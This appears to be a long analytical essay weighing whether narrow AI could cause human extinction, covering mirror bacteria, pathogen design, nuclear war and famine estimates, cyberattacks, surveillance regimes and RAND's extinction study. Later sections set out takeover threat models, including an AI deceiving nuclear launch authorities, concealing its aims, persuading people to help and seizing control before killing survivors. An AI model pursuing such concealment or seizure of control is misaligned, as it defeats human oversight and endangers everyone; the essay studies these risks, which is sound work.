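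If this is right, most of the protections against ordinary pandemics would fail at once. Because the bacteria would grow in soil and water, they would not die out for lack of people to infect. Guards and roadblocks would not keep them out of a town for long. Genetic differences between people might save very few, because everyone's immune system relies on molecules with the same handedness. People who escaped infection would also have to find food while the bacteria attacked crops and livestock.

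The danger from mirror bacteria would come from a single property that has never evolved in a living organism, whereas the danger Sandbrink describes requires someone to optimise several traits at once. A scientist who made a mirror bacterium for harmless reasons could cause a catastrophe by accident.

Whether anyone can make a mirror organism is in serious doubt. Chan and colleagues report that researchers have built mirror-image proteins, nucleic acids and parts of a cell's machinery, but no mirror organism that functions or reproduces. Scientists think mirror bacteria may be possible within decades. Ting Zhu, a biochemist who works on mirror-image molecules, has argued that a complete mirror cell is still a long way off and that fear of it should not stop useful research on the molecules.

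How much harm a mirror bacterium would do is also uncertain. Much of the food available to bacteria has the wrong handedness for a mirror organism, so it might grow slowly or lose out to natural competitors. Adamala and colleagues reply that some nutrients have no handedness, and that the environment and the body may contain enough of them. A mirror bacterium would also be poorly equipped to attack human cells, because the toxins of ordinary bacteria work by fitting their hosts' molecules. But uncontrolled growth in the blood could kill a person without any specialised toxin.

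The evidence on immunity comes from mirror molecules, not whole organisms. Chan and colleagues note that mirror molecules are promising as drugs partly because they last longer in the body and provoke weaker immune responses. Those properties support the warning, but a living bacterium differs from a purified drug, and some immune defences may not depend on handedness. Scientists could settle the question only by making a mirror bacterium, which the group wants to prevent.

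Even the worst case would not necessarily cause human extinction. Some antibiotics have no handedness and might work against mirror bacteria, and people could live behind air filters for a time. Neither would protect farms or wild ecosystems, so survivors would need another source of food for as long as the bacteria persisted, and nobody knows how long that would be. Mirror bacteria are the best reason to think a biological catastrophe could cause extinction, but they do not exist, and nobody has tested the predictions about them.

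AI has a limited role in this so far. Chan and colleagues report that experts expect progress in AI to help overcome some of the obstacles to making mirror molecules and machinery. Participants in a recent National Academies workshop suggested that AI could help design mirror-image proteins or simplify molecular systems to make them easier to synthesise. They added that current models have limited ability to predict how mirror components behave, because there is little data to train them on. AI might make it possible to build a mirror organism sooner, but people would still have to decide to build it.

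The policy response began unusually early, while the technology was still far off. Adamala and colleagues asked scientists not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to support work towards them, unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe. They did not ask for an end to research on mirror molecules in medicine. In 2025 UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on making mirror cells, and scientists held conferences in Paris and Manchester to discuss where research should stop. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* included mirror life among the threats in its annual Doomsday Clock statement. None of these steps is legally binding, but they may still work for some years, because making a mirror organism would require rare expertise and a lot of money, and would bring few benefits that mirror molecules could not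 provide more safely.

### From a design to a pandemic

A design for an ordinary pathogen is harmless until someone produces the pathogen, and the National Academies' committee concluded that AI design tools do not necessarily make production easier. Attackers would need laboratories, materials and practical skill, and they would have to get past the companies that make synthetic DNA, some of which check their orders. They would then have to confirm that the organism did what the model predicted. Even a correct prediction would become less reliable as the pathogen spread and evolved.

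Improvements in design alone may have a limited effect on the chance that an attack succeeds. Suppose an attack requires five steps and a group has a 30% chance of completing each one. Its chance of completing all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If AI doubled the chance of success at the design step, the overall chance would double to about 0.49%, but if it did so at every step, the overall chance would rise 32-fold, to about 7.8%. These numbers are invented, and real steps are not independent, but the danger would grow much faster if AI helped with laboratory work as well as design.

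AI-controlled robotic systems are beginning to help with laboratory work. Chan and colleagues describe one that grew cells about as successfully as people did by hand. Sandbrink notes that the Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes struggled to coordinate large teams in secret. If robots and AI agents could do most of the work, a small group could avoid that problem. Current systems make errors and need human supervision, equipment and maintenance, so they are much more useful to an established laboratory than to an isolated attacker.

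AI can also help people defend against pandemics at several of the same stages. According to Chan and colleagues, researchers used protein language models during the COVID-19 pandemic to predict how the virus would change and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Another tool, AlphaProteo, produced proteins that bound their targets 3 to 300 times more strongly than those from earlier methods. Proteins that bind strongly to part of a virus can become the basis of a drug or a test. Bengio and colleagues think AI for detecting pathogens and developing vaccines and drugs will likely be a key protection, especially because safeguards on the models are imperfect.

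In *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025), Michael Imperiale, who co-chaired the National Academies' committee, makes a similar case but adds that research intended to protect people can also give attackers useful information. Companies face the same problem when they decide who may use their models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one compromise, in which the public version has strong biology safeguards and organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for a less restricted one.

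Defenders can work openly, share data and run large trials, which a secret group cannot do. But an attacker may need to succeed only once, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people. Designing the COVID-19 vaccines took up only a small part of the 586 days before they had reached a billion people. An AI system that designed a vaccine in an hour would barely shorten the wait unless governments had also prepared for trials, manufacturing and delivery.

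## Could narrow AI cause an existential catastrophe without a pandemic?

A small amount of a pathogen can kill people around the world because it multiplies as it spreads. Bombs and poisons do not multiply, and a computer virus copies itself but cannot infect a person. To kill billions of people without a disease, an attacker would need either an enormous supply of weapons or a way to cause most of the deaths indirectly, such as through a famine.

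Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* is an early attempt to list the ways this could happen. It sorts catastrophes by who or what is to blame and by the AI's level of capability, which ranges from narrow AI, through "young" AI that slightly outperforms humans, to "mature" AI that has taken over the world. For narrow AI, it lists accidents in critical infrastructure, misuse of biotechnology, failures of nuclear command systems, drone swarms, mistaken orders to robotic armies, and a state gaining a decisive advantage over its rivals.

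They count only extinction or the end of civilisation as a catastrophe, and they leave probabilities to future work. They expect the danger to peak after AI has begun to improve itself. They think a computer virus with narrow AI would not cause extinction if it affected only one of the areas on their list, but that many such viruses at once, or one that could infect almost every computer, might cause a global catastrophe. They offer no calculation for this, so each route needs its own estimate of how many people it could kill.

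### False alarms in nuclear warning systems

Narrow AI could cause mass death without any new weapon if it set off existing nuclear weapons. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, refused to report a confirmed attack because he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds or thousands of missiles. According to Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*, sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the false alarm. Turchin and Denkenberger count computer errors among the main causes of such near misses. Leaders may have only minutes to decide whether a warning is real.

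AI could make these errors more or less likely. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) notes that American early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track missiles, and that AI could improve how they process and verify information. A better system might have recognised that sunlight caused the 1983 false alarm. But the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that countries are integrating AI into nuclear systems before they have the safety frameworks to manage it.

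Most proposals would keep the final decision with a person. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University also proposes forbidding AI from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. Jiang wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" as well, because the United States and China could use the same words for very different degrees of automation.

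*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) points out that a human decision is only as good as the information behind it. In spring 2026 the US military nearly boarded a Chinese ship after an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly flagged it as carrying components for nuclear weapons. In the Western Journal's *More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*, a defence researcher says that an analyst appears to have used a chatbot to help write the report. People made the decisions throughout, but readers of a fluent summary may lack the kind of simple reason that Petrov had to doubt his computer.

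AI in warning systems would mostly affect *p*, the probability of a catastrophe, by changing how likely a war is to start. The number of deaths would then depend on the number of warheads, their targets and how the climate responds. An AI planning system could recommend a larger attack than a general would have chosen, but the attack would still be limited to the warheads its country had. Catastrophes by this route could therefore be no more severe than the worst nuclear war possible with existing arsenals.

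### How many people could a nuclear war kill?

In the highest estimates, most victims of a nuclear war die of hunger. Burning cities produce soot, and very intense fires can merge into firestorms that carry it into the stratosphere. No rain falls there to wash the soot out, so it could block sunlight for years. A team led by Rutgers University scientists used climate, crop and fishery models to estimate the famine that would follow. The table shows four of their scenarios, with soot in teragrams (Tg), or millions of tonnes.

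| War | Weapons | Soot | Killed directly | Starved by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 Tg | 27 million | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 Tg | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| India–Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 Tg | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and allies–Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 Tg | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

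These figures depend on human choices as well as physics. The Rutgers group assumed that countries would stop trading food and that people would eat half of the grain that now feeds livestock. With 47 Tg of soot, crops would provide about half as many calories as before, but everyone could still have enough to eat if people ate all the crops now used as feed, wasted nothing and shared food equally across the world. With 150 Tg, crop production would fall by about 90%, and no way of sharing the food would feed everyone.

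A group at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, reached a much milder conclusion about a war between India and Pakistan. Reisner et al. (2018), in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, simulated the fires themselves and found that most of the soot would stay low enough for the weather to remove it. The cooling would be brief and mostly around the Arctic. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) traces the disagreement to the amount of soot and the kind of fire each group assumes.

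Alan Robock of Rutgers and his colleagues objected that the Los Alamos simulations had too little fuel and too much wind, ended too soon, and left out the heat that forming clouds release, which helps smoke rise. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), the Los Alamos group tested a range of fuel loads, defended its wind speeds and short simulations, and agreed that the effect of clouds needed more research. The group still thought firestorms unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete, but accepted that nobody could meaningfully assess the probability of a global nuclear winter until researchers had filled critical gaps.

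The Los Alamos result casts doubt on the first row of the table much more than on the others. A contributor to *A non alarmist model of nuclear winter*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Los Alamos studied only weapons of the size that fission alone produces. The estimates of more than 2 billion and more than 5 billion deaths assume 100-kiloton weapons, which start much larger fires.

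Wildfires provide some evidence that soot can rise. Large fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–2020 sent smoke into the stratosphere, where sunlight heated it and made it rise further. But these fires produced at most 0.02 Tg of soot, 250 times less than the smallest war in the table would, and forests burn differently from cities.

Ross (2025) observes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that since the 1980s, scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally expected severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories generally have not. Ross thinks the laboratories have an interest in playing down effects that would make a nuclear first strike self-defeating. That possible conflict of interest is a good reason to want independent checks, but it can't settle how high smoke would rise.

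The National Academies attempted an independent review in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), but it did not settle the question either. The committee ran no models of its own and found that the fires and their emissions were among the most uncertain steps. It judged that a country was more likely to use about half of its arsenal than all of it, and its large-war scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as the Rutgers group's. Later research often takes the amount of soot from earlier work. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026), for example, uses existing simulations with 5 and 150 Tg of soot. A United Nations panel expects to publish its own study in 2027.

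Even the worst estimate is far from extinction. In the Rutgers model, which covers 6.7 billion people, about a billion would survive the largest war. That is 200,000 times the 5,000 people who might be enough to continue the species. Australia could still grow enough wheat to feed its population, and New Zealand would suffer less than most countries. The cooling would peak in the first few years and mostly fade within about a decade. Famine also slows as people die, unlike some diseases, because each death leaves more food for the survivors.

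These estimates leave out radioactive fallout, which would kill more people but would be worst near the targets. The National Academies' committee also says that spreading ice might reflect sunlight and prolong the cold. Humans lived through the last ice age without farms, though in far smaller numbers, so a longer winter would probably be a greater threat to rebuilding than to the survival of the species.

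### Attacks on infrastructure

A cyberattack kills most of its victims indirectly, by cutting off something they need. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) reports that the 2017 WannaCry attack disrupted British hospitals and cost the National Health Service £92 million. AI that found weaknesses in software faster than defenders could repair them might cause far worse disruption. Turchin and Denkenberger note that power generation, transport and food production could once continue without computers but are coming to depend on them completely. They fear that a large enough failure could end technological civilisation and cause famine.

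The number of deaths would depend mainly on how long services stayed off. Hospitals and water companies have some backup power, and most cities hold at least a few days' food, but an outage of several months across many countries could starve huge numbers of people. Gopal and colleagues estimate that the loss of industrial fertiliser would kill 3 billion people. That would still leave more than 5 billion alive, many of them farmers who depend little on computers.

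A long outage is also much harder to cause than a short one. Attackers would have to damage equipment physically, or keep defeating repairs, in many countries with different machines and software. Engineers can disconnect infected systems and run some of them by hand. Turchin and Denkenberger expect security companies to prepare if such viruses appear gradually, but warn that a sudden, synchronised attack would give them no time to prepare. Defenders could also use AI, and might benefit from it more than attackers.

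Turchin and Denkenberger compare civilisation to a multicellular organism, which can die down to its last cell after a very small injury. The comparison overstates how lethal collapse would be, because a liver cell cannot live outside the body, whereas people lived for most of their history without electricity or states. The number of people a cyberattack could kill by itself has a fairly firm limit, well short of everyone. It is harder to say whether civilisation would recover from the worst attacks. If a cyberattack on a nuclear command system started a war, that war could kill as many people as any other nuclear war.

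### Chemical agents and autonomous weapons

AI can help people find new poisons. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) cites a test in which the drug-discovery company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals checked whether its methods could be used to find harmful agents. Kasirzadeh considers the test a warning that such software lowers the technical barriers to making weapons. But an attacker would still have to manufacture enough of the poison to reach everyone.

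Past use of chemical weapons gives a rough idea of how much an attacker would need to kill everyone. In the First World War, armies released about 124,000 tonnes of chemical agents, which killed roughly 90,000 soldiers, fewer than one per tonne. A tonne could kill more people today, because later agents are far more toxic and most civilians have no gas masks. But even if each tonne killed 1,000 times as many people, killing 8.3 billion would take about 11 million tonnes, more than 150 times the total that countries have declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A more toxic molecule would reduce the quantity needed, but the attacker would still have to spread it evenly over every inhabited place.

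Autonomous weapons, unlike poisons, can search for their targets, so moving away or hiding protects people less. But the number of weapons still limits the harm. If each drone killed one person, killing everyone would take billions of drones, along with the factories, energy and transport to support them. A war on that scale would destroy much of the industry that supplied the drones.

Turchin and Denkenberger think that drones are more likely to add to global instability than to cause a catastrophe by themselves. Countries face fewer barriers to escalating a drone war than a nuclear one, and could use drones anonymously. The main exception is a future in which billions of sophisticated robots work with little supervision and a virus turns them against people, which they think could cause extinction. No such population of robots exists, and the robots would have to repair and power themselves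 after killing the people who did this for them. That would require much broader abilities than narrow AI has.

### Could surveillance make a regime permanent?

How many people a weapon can kill matters much less for permanent disempowerment, in which people may survive but lose control of their future. Bales describes how AI could cause this through an extreme concentration of power. In this scenario, a small group with the best access to AI grows richer and stronger. Surveillance and autonomous armies help it suppress opposition, and disinformation makes it harder for everyone else to organise. Bales argues that if such rule lasted long enough, it could be an existential catastrophe because it would destroy humanity's chance of a much better future.

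Turchin and Denkenberger call one version of entrenched rule "computer totalitarianism", in which a global surveillance system works like a world government. A state might use narrow AI to gain a decisive military advantage and then unify the world by force, perhaps promising to prevent other catastrophes. Neither the surveillance nor the weapons would need general intelligence. This makes entrenched rule the clearest candidate for an existential catastrophe that narrow AI could cause without killing most people.

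The argument depends on AI replacing the people rulers have always relied on. A dictator needs soldiers who obey and police who can watch the population. Many regimes have fallen when soldiers refused to shoot, but autonomous weapons would fire when ordered. Software that recognises faces and reads messages could identify dissidents before they found each other, a job that used to require huge numbers of informers.

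Evidence suggests that surveillance weakens opposition. Kasirzadeh cites the use of spyware against opposition politicians in Greece and activists in Poland, and research showing that people censor themselves when they think they may be watched. The evidence on persuasion was weaker when Bales reviewed it in early 2025. Text from language models was about as persuasive as text by humans, but disinformation campaigns had plausibly done little to change election results. Models have improved since then, so that finding may not hold.

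None of this shows that a regime could last forever. If a regime had a 1% chance of falling each year, its chance of lasting 1,000 years would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. For a 50% chance of lasting that long, its yearly risk would have to be about 0.07%. Surveillance might prevent uprisings, but rulers would still die, their successors could fight each other, and the engineers who maintained the system could turn it against them. A regime that controlled only part of the world would also face foreign rivals. Turchin and Denkenberger themselves expect a worldwide computer dictatorship to be fragile and liable to collapse completely.

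Past dictatorships are an imperfect guide, because none could replace its soldiers and informers with machines. Narrow AI could plausibly add decades to a regime's life, which would be terrible for the people under it. To make a regime permanent, AI would probably also have to manage successions, repair itself and adapt to new problems for centuries, and those tasks seem to require general intelligence.

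### Harms that build up over time

Each route discussed so far has its own limit, but several could operate together. Kasirzadeh distinguishes two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The decisive hypothesis is that one abrupt event, usually caused by a superintelligence, leads to extinction or an unrecoverable decline. The accumulative hypothesis is that smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock, perhaps one that a healthier society would have survived, causes an irreversible collapse.

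Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040 called MISTER, which stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and nobody can reliably tell real news from fake. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and people who no longer trust their governments resist efforts to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

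Most of this doesn't require superintelligence, and Kasirzadeh says that the argument also holds for narrower systems with extreme abilities. That is a reason to doubt any attempt to estimate the most harm narrow AI could cause by examining one weapon at a time. For example, a blackout that would kill thousands in a stable country might kill millions in one already at war.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without causing extinction or a permanent loss. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. Interconnection explains why a collapse might spread further than before, but not why it would be permanent, which the hypothesis also requires. COVID-19 is a poor example of permanent damage, because trade and travel recovered within a few years.

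### The argument for an AI polycrisis

Bales makes a related argument that focuses more on how one harm worsens another. He starts from a world like today's, in which no single group dominates, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI has unlimited ambitions. He claims that AI will cause several distinct harms, that these harms will interact to make the total much worse than their sum, and that the result will be an existential catastrophe. He calls this a polycrisis.

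The main way this could happen is that society loses its ability to respond. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest that weakens governments. Repeated attacks could exhaust the institutions that deal with them, much as COVID-19 left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Rich people could buy protection from many of the harms and so have less reason to prevent them. If disinformation also left people unable to agree on what was wrong, even a government with enough money might fail to act.

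Bales sees three ways a polycrisis could become existential. The first is the concentration of power, which is the only one that fits narrow AI well. The second is that people gradually hand most important decisions to AI and cannot take them back, which requires systems competent at a very wide range of work. The third is a takeover by AI that seeks power, which Bales thinks would be easier in a society already weakened by other harms. So even if narrow AI could not cause an existential catastrophe alone, it could make a later one from general AI more likely.

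The interaction may also include feedback. For example, disinformation could damage the economy, and the resulting unemployment could make people more receptive to disinformation. Suppose that an initial harm *h* causes further harm of *k* × *h*, which causes *k*² × *h*, and so on. If *k* is below 1, the total is

*h* / (1 − *k*).

With a *k* of 0.5, the total is twice the initial harm, and with a *k* of 0.9, it is ten times the initial harm. If *k* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. The dispute over whether accumulating harms have a ceiling is partly about *k*, which nobody has measured for AI.

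Bales deliberately leaves out the interactions that would reduce *k*. For instance, a dramatic accident might lead to strict regulation that prevented other harms, and AI could strengthen governments and cyber defences. He wants to explore how things could go badly wrong, and he claims only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve study. This is a reasonable way to find dangers but not to estimate how likely they are, since an equally selective account that included only the helpful interactions would make a catastrophe seem almost impossible.

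Detail can also make a scenario more convincing but less probable. If a story like MISTER needed six developments, and each had a 50% chance given the ones before it, all six would happen about 1.6% of the time. But many other sequences might lead to the same collapse, and each development might make the next much more likely than 50%. Supporting either claim requires evidence about how strongly real disruptions reinforce each other. Kasirzadeh accepts that the accumulative model still needs such evidence and proposes looking for it with computer simulations and historical data.

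## Does extinction require an agent that pursues the survivors?

Even a blackout, a war and a famine that reinforced each other would leave some people alive. The survivors would move away from danger, find other food and keep their distance from strangers. A bomb explodes once, and a disease goes wherever people or animals carry it, so neither can go back for people it missed in a remote valley. To kill the last few thousand people, somebody or something would probably have to find them, work out how they had survived and try another method, perhaps for years after the first attack.

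The main argument that narrow AI could not cause extinction is that extinction requires an agent that pursues the survivors. A narrow system has no goals of its own, so it cannot pursue anyone. If the argument is right, a catastrophe caused with narrow AI might kill billions of people but not everyone. But people might pursue the survivors themselves, and some hazards might reach everyone without pursuit.

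### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

The most direct test of the argument comes from RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy during the Cold War. In May 2025 it published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. Vermeer, who led the project, explained it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

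The team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. One convincing scenario would have refuted this. The team examined nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. It asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would want to, and did not count the collapse of society as success.

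For nuclear war, the hypothesis held. Even if an AI launched all of the roughly 12,000 warheads that nine countries own, the team expected some people to survive. There are too few warheads to hit everyone directly or to contaminate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. The dinosaur comparison is weak evidence, because a much smaller disaster might kill all humans. Famine models in which about a billion people survive support the conclusion more directly.

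The team also considered three ways AI could start such a war: a government gives AI a part in launch decisions, an AI deceives the people with authority to launch, or an AI takes control of the weapons without permission. According to the Los Angeles Times article *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), the team concluded that strict safeguards prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons "at present", but that this could change if governments brought AI into the chain of decisions.

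The result for pandemics was less clear. Vermeer calls them a plausible extinction threat, but the report is more cautious. In the passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team could not determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. The team thought that, with future technology, several pathogens together could probably be made to kill nearly everyone they reached.

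Vermeer thinks the greatest obstacle to extinction is that some communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger. An AI would then have to infect them or kill them in some other way. Vermeer considers this isolation inevitable, but it depends on people noticing the disease in time.

The team concluded that ordinary climate change would not cause extinction either, because people could move to places that were still habitable, even if that meant the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could leave no habitable place on Earth. The report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but adds that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it.

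The study therefore supports the hypothesis less than its sceptical reputation suggests. Only the nuclear case clearly fits it. In the climate case, the team may have found the scenario it was looking for, though people could attempt that scenario without AI.

### What an attacker would need

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four capabilities to cause extinction. It would have to aim to cause extinction, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating without people to maintain it. The last would be necessary because society would collapse before everyone was dead, and the survivors would still be out of reach.

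The team had a single, highly capable AI in mind. With narrow AI, the software could have some of the capabilities and the people who use it could have the rest.

| Capability | Could a narrow system have it? | Could people supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of causing extinction | No | Yes, but very few want to |
| Control of physical systems | Partly, for example by finding flaws in software | Yes, mainly states and insiders |
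| Persuasion and concealment | Partly, for example by writing convincing messages | Yes, but large groups find it hard to keep secrets |
| Operating after society collapses | No | Only for as long as the attackers can support themselves |

People can therefore fill most of the gaps left by a narrow system. The Los Angeles Times notes that in RAND's pandemic scenario, humans oversee and carry out the attack, not an autonomous AI. An AI that had helped with the design would have finished its work before anyone fell ill, so a power failure at its data centre a month later would not stop the pandemic.

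Continuing to operate after the collapse is much harder. An AI needs electricity, cooling and spare parts, and the people who provide them would be dying or in hiding. The RAND team expected the infrastructure that AI now depends on to shut down once enough people had died. Human attackers might outlast the machines, but they would need food and fuel in the same ruined world as the survivors they were pursuing.

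### People who want everyone dead

Very few groups have wanted to kill everyone. Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example, but its beliefs were less consistent than Millett and Snyder-Beattie's account of its aims suggests. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalypse but also taught that faithful members would survive it. The cult had about 10,000 members in Japan alone, which might have been enough to continue the species if they had all survived.

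Some people want humanity to disappear but reject violence. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, for example, asks people to stop having children. Someone who tried to kill everyone would have to be willing to murder billions of people, including friends and family, and would have to find skilled colleagues who felt the same way. Such a group would be small, but extinction would require only one such group.

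Aum's history also shows how hard it is to continue after an attack. In March 1995 its members released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. Police raided the cult's premises two days later and arrested Asahara within two months. A far deadlier attack might leave no police to make arrests, but it would also deprive the attackers of suppliers, transport and doctors.

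Even a well-supplied group in a shelter, trying to kill the remaining survivors, would have to find small communities across several continents without satellites, aircraft or working ports. Its members would have to stay committed for years while seeing what they had done. They would then have to accept their own deaths, or at least have no children, and anyone who changed their mind would be another survivor.

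Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* reports that the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health examined 17 threats and found "extinction potential" in only two, nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI. According to the journal's editorial, the likelihood of both is low.

The commission's category is broader than narrow AI. It includes bioweapons and attacks on health and financial systems, but also the loss of control over a general AI that seeks to eliminate people. In its nuclear assessment, the commission stresses that famine would affect every region of the world, which is a much weaker claim than that famine would kill everyone. The commission's verdict is a reason to take misuse seriously, but it does not show how a terrible attack would lead to the death of the last survivors.

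### Why repeated attacks are different

An attacker who could strike repeatedly might nearly wipe out humanity even if no single strike came close to doing so. If each strike killed 90% of the people still alive, six strikes would reduce 8.3 billion people to 8,300, and a seventh would leave 830.

Now suppose that the survivors learn from each strike, so that the next is half as effective. The first strike would kill 90% of the people alive, the second 45% of those left, the third 22.5%, and so on. However many strikes followed, the population would never fall below about 280 million. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that the outcome depends mainly on whether the attacker adapts as fast as the survivors do.

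A disease can change too, through mutation. But natural selection favours strains that spread well, and reaching a few dozen people on a remote island gives a strain no advantage. An intelligent attacker could prioritise those people. If they were avoiding strangers, it could learn this and switch to a method that didn't rely on contact between people. This ability to target survivors and adapt to their defences is the strongest reason to think that an agent could be far more dangerous than any weapon it used.

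The protection a refuge needs also depends on whether an agent is pursuing the survivors. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* recommends isolation to protect a refuge from the catastrophe, and secrecy to protect it from other people afterwards. A remote refuge that everyone knows about could be as safe from a disease as a hidden one, but secrecy could matter more than distance if an attacker were looking for survivors.

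### Hazards that reach everyone without searching

RAND's climate scenario is the clearest exception to the pursuit argument. Nobody would have to look for survivors if nowhere on Earth were cool enough to live in, and the greenhouse gases would stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The Sociable lists the minimum capabilities an AI would need for this: organising large-scale chemical production, hiding its intentions and actions, and aiming to cause extinction. The list leaves out operating without human support, although the RAND team's general conclusion is that an AI would need this ability.

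The effort would come before the catastrophe instead of after it. Vermeer estimates that making the planet uninhabitable would take a few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the plastic people produce in a year. The scenario is therefore physically possible, but production on that scale would be extremely hard to hide. In 2018 scientists reported that global emissions of one banned industrial gas had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, less than one ten-thousandth of Vermeer's figure, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

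A narrow chemistry model could do very little of this work. Somebody would have to build or take over a vast industry, run it for years and deceive inspectors in many countries. A large state might have the resources, but its leaders would be destroying their own country too. The scenario shows that extinction is physically possible without an agent that pursues the survivors, but it is much weaker evidence that narrow AI could cause it.

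Mirror bacteria would be another exception if they persisted in the environment longer than people could shelter from them. A disease that spread unnoticed would also reduce the need for pursuit, although anyone who had escaped infection by chance could still hide once the deaths began.

A combination of hazards could also make an agent that pursues the survivors less necessary. The RAND team thought that a capable attacker would probably combine methods, in which case no single method would need to kill almost everyone. It added that a small surviving population would be far more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. For example, a volcanic eruption could kill the remaining members of a group that was already struggling to feed itself.

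Extinction therefore may not require an agent that pursues the survivors. To kill everyone, a hazard must either find the survivors or be present everywhere they could live, for longer than they can shelter from it. Nuclear war and ordinary epidemics do neither, but extreme heating or mirror bacteria might be that widespread and last that long.

### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, thinks RAND used the wrong threshold. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), argues that an AI could take control without killing more than a small fraction of the population. In May 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about one in 8,000 of the country's people. At the same rate, the world would surrender after about a million deaths. Once in control, an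 AI could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

The Dutch case makes surrender look easier than it would be worldwide. Germany had already invaded, the Dutch government continued the war from London, and most people expected to live if they stopped fighting. Nobody would surrender to an enemy known to want everyone dead, though an AI could hide that aim. The Observatory's main point does not depend on the exact ratio. Conquerors rarely need to kill most of the people they conquer. RAND's study also left out permanent disempowerment, which an AI could cause without killing everyone.

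One commenter on the reply objected that this changes the subject, since losing control does not make nuclear weapons better at killing everyone. A response in the same discussion points out that a ruler can order part of a population to kill the rest, as past genocides show, and need not hurry. The response is a good answer if the ruler is an AI that keeps the same aim indefinitely. It also weakens RAND's claim that an AI would have to survive without human support, because people who believed they were safe, or had no choice, might keep the power stations running until machines could replace the workers.

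None of this makes narrow AI more dangerous by itself. Governing a conquered world while secretly planning to kill its people would take broad abilities and a lasting goal. Human rulers with narrow AI might keep power for a long time, but they would depend on the people they ruled and would have no reason to kill them all. If the Observatory is right, extinction is easier for a general AI to cause than RAND thought, but it still requires an agent.

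The Observatory's other main objection is that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change. It argues that predicting what a superintelligence would do means looking inside a mind far smarter than the forecaster's. A commenter replied that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, and that critics should name one that RAND missed.

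The Observatory has the stronger argument if the AI is a superintelligence. Nobody can list everything that such a system might invent, so the failure of three known methods is little evidence that the rest would fail. The objection has less force for narrow AI, because people would still have to recognise a new hazard, produce it and decide to use it. But the list of known hazards can grow. Mirror bacteria received little public attention before December 2024, and AI for chemistry or biology could uncover another hazard of the same kind.

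### A strict bound or a low probability?

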